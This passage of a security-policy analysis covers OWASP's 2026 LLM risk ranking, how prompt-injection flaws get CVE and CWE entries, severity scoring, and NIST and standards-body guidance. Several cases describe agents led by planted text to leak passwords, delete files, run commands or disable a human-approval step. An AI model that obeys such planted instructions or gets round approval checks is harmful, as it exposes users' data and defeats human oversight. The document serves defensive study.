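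The example uses scores because a weighted average of ranks would probably not produce OWASP's result. Prompt injection came first in the vote and no better than eleventh in the incidents, so its average rank would be at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). A risk that came second in both would average 2 and finish ahead of it. Sensitive Information Disclosure probably did about that well, since OWASP found that the vote and the incidents agreed closely on it. So either prompt injection won the vote by a wide margin and the method counted the margin, or the project leaders adjusted the outcome. ReversingLabs reports that the 75/25 balance determined every final rank, which favours the first explanation.

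### Two large disagreements

OWASP attributes prompt injection's low incident count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the project's argument that security teams fight injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the incident count understates the risk.

Voters, by contrast, ranked misinformation near the bottom, though it ranked near the top in the incident data. This was the widest gap on the list, and misinformation rose two places, to seventh. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) suggests that many teams still judge this risk by how people used chatbots, when a person would normally read the answer before anything happened. An agent may act on a wrong answer directly. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant invents a security flaw and files an urgent report,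 and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw.

That is a fair point about agents, but the voters may have had another reason. Misinformation usually has no attacker. Its causes include hallucinations (answers that a model makes up), ambiguous prompts and biased data, so security specialists may reasonably see much of it as outside their job. The records probably also came from a different source, since there is little reason to give a wrong answer a number in a vulnerability database. Most presumably came from the database of AI harms, where a high count is evidence that models cause harm by being wrong but only weak evidence about what attackers are doing.

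### Strong defences or missing records?

The "defense effect" is plausible, since an injection that a company blocks normally leaves no public trace. But the same argument could be used to explain away almost any low count. For example, OWASP moved Improper Output Handling down to last place. If that risk also produced few records, good defences might be the reason, since web developers have decades of practice at checking untrusted output before they use it.

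The explanation also fits awkwardly with what Wilson told ReversingLabs, that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, many injections should be getting through. Both claims can still be true if most of the protection comes from limits on what the agent can do. An agent that follows a planted instruction but has no way to send data out may never cause an incident that anyone reports. In that case, the low count would offer little reassurance to a company whose agents have no such limits.

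A rival explanation is that many successful injections never enter vulnerability databases, which mostly describe flaws in widely used products. If an attacker hijacks an agent that a bank built for its own staff, there may be no public product to list, and the bank has reasons not to disclose the attack. Even for public products, only some injections qualify for a CVE record (the next section explains the rules).

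Security statistics have had this problem before. OSVDB's *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* (2015) criticised a news story claiming that SQL injection flaws had reached their highest level in three years. The figures came from the US National Vulnerability Database, which took its data from CVE, and CVE was open about not promising to cover every public disclosure. OSVDB ran a competing database, so it had an interest in making this criticism, but the objection is sound because a change in such a count can come from how people keep the records as well as from the flaws.

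OWASP's sorting of the records could have lowered the count for prompt injection further. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 edition that arranges the ten risks in rings, with entry points on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and final impacts at the centre. Prompt injection is an entry point, but public records often describe the impact in more detail than the cause. If the classifiers gave each record a single category, they could have counted a data leak that began with an injection only as Sensitive Information Disclosure.

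The results partly fit this pattern. Sensitive Information Disclosure did well in the incident data, and Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that the data raised Misinformation and Unbounded Consumption above their places in the vote. All three describe what happens to the victim. Excessive Agency fits less well, because the incident data also supported its high rank even though it describes a condition that makes an attack worse.

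Better data could separate these explanations:

- **Attempts and successes.** Companies could log how many injections reach their agents and how many work. If defences explain the low count, injections should succeed much more often against poorly defended agents than against well-defended ones doing similar work.
- **The share that becomes public.** Researchers could take confirmed injections from bug bounty programmes, penetration tests and incident response firms, then check how many appear in a public database. They could do the same for improper output handling. A much lower share for injections would point to missing records.
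- **More than one category per record.** Reviewers could reread a sample of the 6,639 records and mark every category that applies. If prompt injection often turns up as the first step, the sorting hid part of it.

Injections hidden in images, audio and video offer another test of the "defense effect". Invicti calls these injections mostly undefended, so the effect should be weak for them. If they often succeed in practice but rarely appear in public databases, defenses cannot explain the low count. A low count alone would be weak evidence, because attackers may have tried them less often.

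Missing records probably explain at least part of the gap. Some incidents stay private and vulnerability databases limit what they accept, so the count would be low even if nobody's defences worked well. Either way, the public count understates how often attackers try to inject prompts, so OWASP had good reason to keep prompt injection at the top. The cause of the low count matters more to a company deciding what to do. It can copy the teams with good defences if those defences explain the count, but if missing records explain it, injections may be succeeding against those same teams without anyone outside hearing about it.

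### What the moves in rank reflect

Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third in 2026, and Unbounded Consumption rose further, from tenth to sixth. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth. Excessive Agency's rise got most of the attention, and Invicti mistakenly calls it the biggest on the list.

Changes in what companies deploy explain much of the movement in the ranking. Jeremy London of the security company Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list was new, but that by 2026 agents with memory and access to tools were the norm. A chatbot that can only answer questions has little agency to abuse. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), from the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, notes that little was added to the text of the Excessive Agency entry in the new edition, and concludes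 that a risk people already knew about had become real as agents spread.

The voters were also moving in this direction before OWASP counted any incidents. In the 2025 edition, votes alone moved Excessive Agency up from eighth to sixth and Improper Output Handling down from second to fifth. But Misinformation's rise from ninth in 2025 to seventh in 2026 probably came from the new method, because the 2026 voters again placed it near the bottom.

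The evidence that attackers changed their behaviour is weaker. Michael Bargury of Zenity said in OWASP's announcement that Excessive Agency is where expert judgement and the incident record "agree most clearly". But more agents will produce more incidents even if each agent is no more likely to be attacked than before. Separating that growth from a change in attackers' behaviour would require dividing the incidents by the number of agents in use and excluding flaws that only researchers had exploited.

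The fall of Improper Output Handling to tenth place is even harder to interpret. One entry in a ranked list can rise only if another falls, and Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that this one dropped because the risks above it had become more urgent. Its scope grew in 2026, and a company would be mistaken to stop checking its model's output because of the lower rank.

Larry Maccherone, who runs the technology company Lumenize, disagrees with the new emphasis on agency. He argued to ReversingLabs that agents need enough freedom to find and repair their own security gaps, and that restricting them could leave companies less secure. That may be true of agents that repair software, but it is a poor argument for letting an assistant that only needs to read a mailbox also send email from it. OWASP's entry describes this kind of excess.

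The ranking seems to reflect what practitioners see being deployed more closely than what attackers are doing. That is reasonable for a list meant to guide spending, since a company needs to protect the systems it is installing now. But it makes the list poorly suited to measuring trends in attacks, particularly between 2025 and 2026, when OWASP changed its method as well as its ranks. The next edition will allow a much fairer comparison if OWASP keeps the same weights and sources.

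## How single flaws in AI products get CVE numbers

OWASP's incident count drew on public vulnerability databases, which generally identify flaws by numbers from the CVE program. MITRE runs the program with backing from the US cyber security agency CISA. A shared number lets the researcher who found a flaw, the vendor and its customers be sure they are discussing the same problem.

A flaw usually goes through these steps:

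1. Someone finds the flaw and reports it to the vendor.
2. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that the program allows to assign numbers, decides whether the flaw qualifies. The CNA is typically the vendor or a security research company.
3. The CNA publishes a CVE record with a description and the affected versions.
4. The CNA cites an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's list of types of weakness.
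5. The CNA or another organisation scores the severity from 0 to 10, normally with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).
6. NIST lists the record in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and may add missing details, which is called enrichment.
7. Customers' scanning tools compare the records with the software they have installed.

The CVE process suits conventional bugs because they can be traced to a faulty version, reproduced with a test and removed with an update, but none of this may be possible for a prompt injection.

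### A prompt injection in GitLab

CVE-2024-3303, a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, fitted the process well. GitLab is a platform where software teams store code and track problems as "issues", which can be private. A researcher called joaxcar reported that an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The report came through GitLab's bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding flaws. GitLab is a CNA and published the record on 13 February 2025. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists the affected versions as 16.0 up to the fixed releases 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. A mirror site's page, *CWE 1427*, lists the severity as 6.4, or medium.

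An administrator can use this record without understanding prompt injection, by checking her version number and upgrading. The record is much less useful to someone building a similar assistant. The description doesn't explain what GitLab changed, and GCVE's *CWE 1427* marks both linked reports as requiring permission to read. An outsider therefore can't tell whether GitLab limited what the assistant could read or only blocked the wording that joaxcar used.

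Twenty months later, GitLab published another prompt-injection record, CVE-2026-96893, which GCVE's *CWE-1427* reproduces. A logged-in user could insert content into an AI agent's instructions and possibly cause commands to run as other users. The flaw affected only versions from 19.1 onwards, so newer code probably introduced it, and it doesn't mean that the earlier fix failed. But fixing the earlier flaw had not protected GitLab's later AI features from the same type of weakness.

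### Reporting a flaw and finding someone to number it

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% gave researchers no channel for reporting flaws. Vendors that did have one were less consistent about accepting reports of attacks on models, such as prompt injection, than reports of ordinary software flaws.

A report that reaches the vendor may still be hard to confirm. *FLARE-AI* (2026) points out that a model has no clear dividing line between an exploited and an unexploited state. If an injection works in three attempts out of twenty, the vendor has to decide whether that counts as a flaw, and then whether three failed attempts after a fix are evidence that the fix worked. MITRE's entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, advises developers to run the same test several times and to repeat it whenever the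 model changes. Model changes also make version numbers less reliable, because a company can switch to a new model without changing its application's version number, and an attack that had stopped working could start working again.

One flaw may also involve several products. Context7 supplies programming documentation to coding agents through MCP. An attacker could put malicious text in its custom instructions, and a connected agent that asked for documentation might then send out passwords and delete files. The record, CVE-2026-75130, lists Context7 as the affected product but doesn't list the coding agents that would have carried out the attack. That seems sensible, since Context7 delivered the text, but a customer searching for flaws in her coding agent would not find this one.

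The security company VulnCheck assigned that number. When no CNA has a product in its scope, the request can go to a CNA of last resort. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* allow such a CNA to save effort by not notifying suppliers who are not CNAs. At a CVE Program (2026) forum on 30 July, Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools now find flaws in abandoned projects and in components buried inside other products, where it may be unclear who should assign the number.

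These problems can delay a record by months. The Context7 flaw became public on 5 March 2026, according to its record, but VulnCheck didn't publish that record until 18 August. A prompt injection flaw in MoviePilot, an open-source program with an AI agent, had a record three days after public disclosure. These are single cases, so they show only how much the delay can vary.

### What deserves a number

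According to Zafran's *No CVE No Problem*, the CVE program set up a working group on AI in August 2024 to work out which problems in AI systems should get a CVE number. By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook covering prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025) show that the group thought most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. The Board was still discussing whether to publish the guidance as a white paper or a blog post.

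NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues the same position more fully. CVE policy defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA proposes two tests for a flaw in a model: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks such a guarantee, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no, because any model that outsiders can query freely is open to the same families of attack, and giving each model its own number would only record the same problem again.

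NVIDIA allows one exception, for a particular file of model weights that contains a hidden trigger because someone deliberately poisoned the training data. Users can identify and remove that specific file. Even then, NVIDIA would often prefer to handle the problem by checking where data and models come from.

Some recent CVE records support NVIDIA's position. CVE-2026-78379 concerns Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, where a person was supposed to approve any code before the agent ran it. A crafted prompt could make the agent use a second tool to pass a setting that turned off this approval step. Amazon fixed the flaw in ordinary code in version 0.8.5. A record against the underlying model would have directed users to the wrong component.

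NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, where the fault lies in the application that passes unsafe input to the database, not in the database itself. The comparison is imperfect because, as David C warned, a language model cannot separate commands from data as a database can. Assigning the CVE to the application therefore makes its developer responsible for a flaw they may be unable to fix.

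Zafran, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities, argues that problems specific to AI take longer to fix after discovery because they lack identifiers. This argument is most convincing when one version of a model follows planted instructions much more often than the next, since a developer would want to know that before choosing between them. That difference can pass NVIDIA's second test, but a register limited to applications would not include it.

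The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a separate register that accepts reports of flaws in AI systems from contributors, but Krawczyk and colleagues counted only 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023. AVID also focuses on problems that arise during development, so it would be poorly suited to recording attacks on agents already in use. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes separate identifiers for safety hazards. Without a central body to assign them, the companies that build the AI systems would do so. The paper concedes that this could lead to overlapping numbers and confusion, but considers it better than having no identifiers.

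NVIDIA's rule seems right for most prompt injections, because a CVE record is most useful when it leads to an update or a change of settings. But the rule doesn't cover measurable differences between models. A published test result, with the number of attempts and successes, would describe these differences better than a CVE record, which has to call each version either affected or unaffected.

### The CWE entry for prompt injection

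A CWE entry describes a type of weakness, which lets people group flaws from unrelated products. The entry for prompt injection is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". Its history is in CIRCL's *CWE-1427*:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 March 2023 | A contributor called Manjesh24 submits a proposal covering prompt injection |
| 22 August 2023 | JosephTLucas submits another |
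| 21 June 2024 | Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submits the proposal credited as the entry's source |
| 13 September 2024 | CWE's AI working group contributes feedback from several meetings |
| 19 November 2024 | MITRE publishes the entry in CWE 4.16 |
| September 2025 to April 2026 | MITRE revises the references, examples of real flaws and links to other entries |
| 28 October 2026 | MITRE revises the worked examples in CWE 5.0 |

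Almost 20 months passed between the first proposal and publication. The entry's status is still "Incomplete".

MITRE has made other changes to the list to cover AI. Version 4.20, in April 2026, grouped existing weaknesses related to AI products into a new view but added no weaknesses. Version 5.0 added 16, for a total of 956, and allows entries to describe stages of AI development that ordinary software lacks, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

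Few CVE records cite CWE-1427. CIRCL listed 29 in mid-November 2026, up from 19 in GCVE's copy a month earlier. The CVE program published more than 100,000 records of all kinds between January and November. A CNA can choose a different CWE entry or none, so a search for CWE-1427 alone will miss some prompt injections that have CVE numbers.

This is partly due to MITRE's own guidance. In a note on CWE-1427, MITRE warns that a different entry may fit better when an application builds its prompts from untrustworthy outside content, and gives indirect prompt injection as an example. The email attack and many other attacks on agents use this form of injection. CNAs have classified such flaws in different ways. VulnCheck filed the MoviePilot flaw, in which instructions hidden in web pages could make an agent run commands, under CWE-1427 alone. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a similar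 flaw in Eclipse Theia, a tool for writing software, under both CWE-1427 and an entry for including functions from an untrusted source.

MITRE's advice on defence is also doubtful. It files CWE-1427 under command injection and rates cleaning user input as highly effective. In its worked example, an application asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE numbers, and an attacker adds an extra instruction after one of them. The fix is to accept only text in the form of a CWE number, which works because the range of valid input is so narrow. An email assistant has to accept almost any text, so it has no equivalent check. MITRE acknowledges in the same entry that a model often has no way to recognise a malicious instruction. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, lists no technique against this weakness, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*.

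### Scoring the severity

CVSS scores a flaw on factors such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, what privileges the attack requires and how badly the attack damages confidentiality. It has no field for how often an attack succeeds.

*SkillVetBench* (2026), a study of security risks in add-on packages for agents, reports an average CVSS score of 3.57 for prompt injection, in the low band. Packages that exposed data averaged 1.84. The paper argues that a static score cannot represent harm from the instructions an agent follows while it runs. It also proposes its own scoring method, and evidence that CVSS works poorly supports the case for that method.

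Published records are more mixed. Amazon scored the Strands flaw at 9.2 under CVSS version 4.0 and 8.1 under version 3.1. MoviePilot's flaw scored 8.7 and 8.8 under the same two versions. A prompt injection in OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product, scored only 5.3 and 4.3 because it revealed the assistant's hidden instructions and nothing more. CVSS can evidently produce a high score when someone has shown that an injection leads to running code. Scoring is harder for a package or assistant whose effect depends on what each customer connects to it, because a single published score cannot suit every customer.

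OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to account for this. It adds a second score, from 0 to 10, for ten features of the agent, including its autonomy, tools, memory and ability to modify itself. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, gives the calculation for version 0.5:

AIVSS = (CVSS score + agent score) ÷ 2 × threat maturity × mitigation factor

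One threat in that analysis is the reuse of a valid mandate, the authorisation for an agent to make a payment. The threat has a CVSS score of 8.9. The paper gives one version of the attack an AIVSS score of 6.3, using a threat maturity of 0.97 and a mitigation factor of 1. These figures imply an agent score of about 4.

Adding the agent's features lowered the score from high to medium because AIVSS averages the CVSS score with an agent score. With the same multipliers, the agent score would have to reach about 9.5 to keep the original 8.9 unchanged, while a minor flaw with a CVSS score of 3.6 and an agent score of 7 would rise to 5.1. AIVSS therefore corrects low scores for injections in powerful agents, but a team that sorted its work by AIVSS could postpone a serious flaw because the agent was fairly simple. A formula that only added points for risky features would avoid that.

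AIVSS seems to have few users outside research. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, but *Beyond the Mandate* still used version 0.5 in August. The recent CVE records described here all have CVSS scores but no AIVSS scores. The record format could hold them, since it has a field for "other" metrics that CISA already uses to add its own assessment of exploitation and impact.

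### More than twice as many records in 2026

People who track CVE records must divide their attention between agent flaws and every other kind. CNAs published 106,057 records in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 47,801 in all of 2025, according to the monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) had raised his projection for the year by 50%, to 65,632, but the number of published records passed that total in September.

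| Month | Published in 2025 | Forecast for 2026 | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 3,725 | 5,761 | 9,756 |
| August | 3,498 | 5,499 | 12,252 |
| September | 4,312 | 5,736 | 14,922 |
| October | 4,235 | 5,784 | 17,001 |
| November | 3,009 | 5,593 | 17,223 |

AI-assisted discovery is very likely the main cause. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find vulnerabilities by itself, and gave selected partners access so they could fix their software. Epoch AI (2026) tracked 21 large vendors and open-source projects to exclude less reliable sources. In July, these vendors and projects published about 2,500 high- or critical-severity flaws, roughly five times the monthly record before the announcement. Epoch AI cautions that more people may also have been looking for bugs. The count of published records does not show how much of the increase came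 from better tools and how much from more people looking, although better tools also give people a reason to look.

More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE program's July forum on this growth. Some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Many reports were duplicates or false alarms, and polished writing was no longer a sign that a report was sound. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described reports that cited files and functions the project didn't contain. Other participants said AI had helped them reproduce flaws and draft records, but many teams still had growing backlogs. The organisers treated their poll as a trial, and people with backlogs had more reason to attend, so the poll is better evidence of which problems exist than of how common they are.

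Jerry Gamblin, whose forecast appears above, told the forum that talk of an "apocalypse" was misguided. He said that CVE exists to name flaws, that only a small share of them need urgent action, and that a longer list partly reflects better reporting. Several speakers agreed that the number of disclosed flaws was growing much faster than the number exploited. This is a good answer for customers worried about the total, but it is less reassuring for the people who check each report, because they have to examine a flaw before they know whether it matters.

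Automation will help with some steps more than others. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said that models tend to exaggerate severity when asked for a number, but can do better when judging each part of CVSS separately. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University found that models are better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing the exact CWE entry. Prompt injection will probably be difficult for models, since human CNAs already file similar injections differently.

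The program has also designed a pilot that would let frontier AI companies assign numbers to flaws they find in other people's products. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets an initial period of six months, followed by a review. A participating company must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate the finding, name the type of weakness and identify the affected versions as precisely as it can. It cannot assign a number if the supplier is already a CNA. For other suppliers, it can assign a number and publish the record after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

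The 72-hour rule should help with small agent projects that have no security staff, though three days is little time for a volunteer to test a fix. The evidence rules favour conventional bugs, which an AI company can reproduce reliably. Under the pilot, vendors such as GitLab and Microsoft would still decide whether a prompt injection in their own products should get a CVE number.

### NIST stops enriching every record

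On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE record. NIST (2026) attributed this to a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. Its staff analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that day that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

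NIST now enriches priority records first. It has always prioritized flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited, and it now also uses a formal definition of critical software to set priorities. Other records still appear in the NVD, with the label "Lowest Priority". NIST moved its backlog of records published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has provided one. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, and it will do so as resources allow.

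EchoLeak received two different severity scores, which showed customers that experts could disagree. Under the changed scoring process, customers would normally see only the vendor's score for a similar flaw, unless someone asked NIST for another.

Missing product details may matter more, because scanners commonly identify software by a standard product name called CPE. Tenable's *Why the approaching flood of vulnerabilities changes everything* (2026) warns that a record without a severity score, a CPE or a CWE entry is "functionally invisible" to most automated tools. Tenable sells such tools, but it is also well placed to know what data they need.

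GitLab and Amazon included CPEs for their own products in the agent records described above. VulnCheck's records for Context7, MoviePilot and REMS have severity scores and a CWE entry but no CPE, and none of the three lists a fixed version. Small products like these are unlikely to count as critical software, so NIST may not add a CPE unless attackers start exploiting the flaw or someone asks for one. A company that relies on its scanner could run one of these products for months without an alert. Until NIST adds the CPE, the company can keep its own list of the agents, add-ons and MCP servers it uses and search the CVE records for them by name.

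Even a complete CVE record would not help a vulnerability scanner check a hosted agent. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had no version to check and no update to install. The record mainly gave them a reason to ask what the assistant had been able to read before the fix.

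## How NIST and the formal standards bodies write guidance on AI attacks

NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database and also writes guidance that companies and government agencies use to protect AI systems. The most important parts for agents are a taxonomy of attacks, which has a new edition out for public comment, and a planned set of security controls. Formal standards bodies such as ISO and ETSI also write security requirements for AI. NIST decides what its guidance will contain, while the formal bodies need their national members' approval.

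### From concept paper to final version

NIST usually begins by asking the public questions in a request for information, or by describing what it plans to write in a concept paper. It may then circulate an outline or an early partial draft before releasing the first full version, called the initial public draft. Anyone can comment on that draft before a deadline, and NIST's staff decide what to change without holding a vote. They sometimes issue a second draft before the final version. Private companies normally don't have to follow the guidance.

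The Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general cyber security framework to AI, shows how long guidance can take to write. NIST published the concept paper in February 2025, then held workshops and working sessions. In December it released the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) as a "preliminary draft", a stage before the initial public draft. Slides from May 2026, 15 months after the concept paper, list the initial public draft as still to come and a second public draft as possible (NIST, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions*, 2026).

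The comments exposed a serious gap. Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the preliminary draft had no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another. Others asked NIST to add a section on agents or to cover them throughout. In May NIST showed participants three ways to do this, with sample text. One sample recommends giving each agent its own traceable identity and keeping passwords in a secure store, not in code or prompts. The extra round of comments probably improved the profile, but OWASP had published a list of agent risks in the same month as the preliminary draft.

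### The attack taxonomy and its editions

NIST began work on a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning before ChatGPT was released. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) was already reviewing comments on an early draft in December 2020.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | NIST reviews comments on the early draft, NISTIR 8269 |
| 8 March 2023 | New draft, numbered AI 100-2, with comments open until 30 September |
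| January 2024 | First final edition |
| March 2025 | Second final edition |
| 9 November 2026 | Draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102 E2026, with comments open until 18 December |

The comment period in 2023 lasted almost seven months. *NIST closes comment period on draft report addressing ‘adversarial machine learning’* (Mitchell, 2023) reports that NIST chose a long period to encourage extensive public involvement. The current comment period lasts 39 days. If NIST then needs three or four months to revise the text, as it did last time, the final version will appear in spring 2027, about two years after the previous edition.

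In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by five characteristics:

- **Type of system.** Predictive AI classifies things or makes forecasts, while generative AI produces new content such as text.
- **Stage of the life cycle.** An attacker may strike while developers are training the model or after they have deployed it.
- **Goals.** The attacker may want to make the system unavailable, corrupt its results, extract private information or misuse the model for something its developer forbids.
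- **Capabilities.** These include control over training data or over the documents that a deployed model reads.
- **Knowledge.** Some attacks require details of the model's internals and others need none.

The email attack from the first section targets a deployed generative system to extract private information. The attacker only has to control one message that the model will read, and doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model. Someone who corrupts the training data may have the same goal but needs very different access. Defenders can use this distinction to work out who can act against each attack, since a company that buys an assistant can limit which mail it reads but usually can't control its training.

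The 2025 edition also introduced an index that gives each attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. Cisco, where two of the edition's co-authors worked, pointed out that this makes it easier for outside documents to refer to individual attacks. Counting the index's entries overstates the number of attacks, though, because an attack that serves several goals appears under each of them. The generative AI half has 20 entries but only 13 different attacks.

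That edition has two paragraphs on agents in 60 pages of main text. Vassilev and colleagues note that agents inherit the weaknesses of the models they use, and that an attacker could hijack an agent to run code or steal data. They describe security research on agents as "still in its early stages". The index entry for compromising connected resources covers an assistant that forwards a user's email to an attacker, but there is no entry for tool poisoning or memory poisoning.

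The advice on defence has held up better. Vassilev and colleagues suggested nine months before David C that designers assume prompt injection can happen. For instance, designers might use several models with different permissions, so that the model reading an untrusted web page cannot send anything.

The November 2026 draft moves agents from those two paragraphs to the centre of the document. It has a separate index for attacks on agents. NIST intends both this and the general index for "fine-grain referencing", so a contract or test report could cite a particular attack on an agent. The classification has changed much less. In the draft's abstract, Vassilev and colleagues still arrange attacks by type of method, life-cycle stage and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

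The 2024 edition of NIST's taxonomy added a preliminary section on generative AI, a little over a year after ChatGPT came out. NIST says it restructured that section in the next edition to reflect how businesses were using the technology. The taxonomy does eventually cover large changes, but a company that adopts a new kind of system early will probably have to manage without its guidance.

### Control overlays for AI

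A taxonomy describes attacks but doesn't require anyone to address them. NIST sets requirements in SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security and privacy controls. The current revision, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), covers threats ranging from hostile attacks to human error and natural disasters. US federal agencies have to use these controls, and many companies use them voluntarily.

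An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue of controls to a particular situation. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines one as a fully specified set of controls with supplementary guidance. NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI, known as COSAiS, on 14 August 2025. The concept paper covered five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. NIST assumes that securing AI takes largely the same controls as securing any other software, so an organisation that already uses SP 800-53 shouldn't have to start again.

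NIST (2026) explains in an annotated outline from January how its staff will build each overlay. They match the attacks and mitigations in the 2025 taxonomy with controls in SP 800-53. They then identify which of those controls an organisation should already have, assuming it protects its systems to the level NIST calls "moderate". Finally, they adapt the controls to the use in question. Each entry gives the identifier of the attack it addresses.

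One of the outline's examples is AC-06, Least Privilege. For predictive AI, NIST would tell organisations to work out the minimum access that each user, service, model and data pipeline needs. The same control also suits agents well. For example, it could let a support agent read a customer's order but not change the bank details on the account.

Other controls are harder to transfer to agents. SI-10(05), which NIST is considering for the predictive overlay, restricts a system's inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. That is realistic for one of the outline's use cases, a model that predicts equipment failures from a company's own sensors, but not for an agent that reads email from strangers. NIST therefore can't reuse the predictive overlay for agents without changes.

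NIST's schedule has slipped. It originally aimed to publish a first public draft early in the 2026 financial year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the draft to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. It put agents in the last of four volumes and said it would finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. In May, NIST was still drafting the general methodology and the predictive volume.

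On 20 October NIST renamed the project COSIS, replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" to comply with an executive order. In early December, nearly 16 months after the concept paper, the January outline was still the latest document on the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

Starting with predictive AI was reasonable in 2025. Vassilev and colleagues wrote that year that it still accounted for most industrial uses of AI, and it is probably a simpler case for testing the method. The choice looks worse now that so many companies use agents.

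### The agent standards initiative

NIST started a second line of work through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests commercial AI systems and is the industry's main contact in the US government. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that in January and February 2026, CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, asked the public for information on securing agents and announced listening sessions on barriers to AI adoption. The NCCoE separately published a concept paper on identifying agents and controlling their access.

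CAISI received more than 500 responses on agent security. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the most frequent requests, including a profile or overlay written for agents, narrowly limited credentials, and monitoring that lets operators undo an agent's actions. Respondents also wanted a layer of fixed rules to enforce policy, so that safety would not depend on the model's judgement. NIST had already proposed an agent overlay the previous August, and it plans to use the responses when writing it.

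If an agent works under an employee's account, investigators may not be able to tell from the logs whether the agent or the employee deleted a file. In its identity project, the NCCoE is looking at how existing standards could give agents separate identities, link them to the people they act for and trace the source of the data they use. This would help investigators reconstruct a prompt injection, though it wouldn't stop one.

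Of the NIST documents in the table below, only the 2025 taxonomy is final:

| Document | Latest stage | Treatment of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy, 2025 edition | Final | Two paragraphs |
| Taxonomy, 2026 edition | Initial public draft | Main subject, with a separate index |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, under revision in May 2026 | NIST was considering how to add them |
| Overlay for predictive AI | Annotated outline | Outside its scope |
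| Overlay for agents | Planned | Covers single agents and groups |
| Agent identity project | Concept paper | Identity and permissions |

### Standards that need a vote

At ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, experts nominated by national standards bodies write a draft. They try to resolve objections as they go, because ISO requires consensus, which it defines as the absence of sustained opposition on important points. The national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on a Draft International Standard. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If the draft still needs technical changes, there is a second, eight-week ballot. A project can take three years, and members review each published standard at least every five years.

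ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission are writing ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. It reached the Draft International Standard stage in 2025. It applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI, and its scope is not specific to agents.

The European text from ETSI is further along. ETSI based it on a code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025. A technical committee can approve a Technical Specification by itself, and TS 104 223 came out that April. A full European Standard also needs a public enquiry and a vote by national standards bodies, which added roughly eight months. That version, EN 304 223, is dated December 2025. It took longer, but national bodies must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

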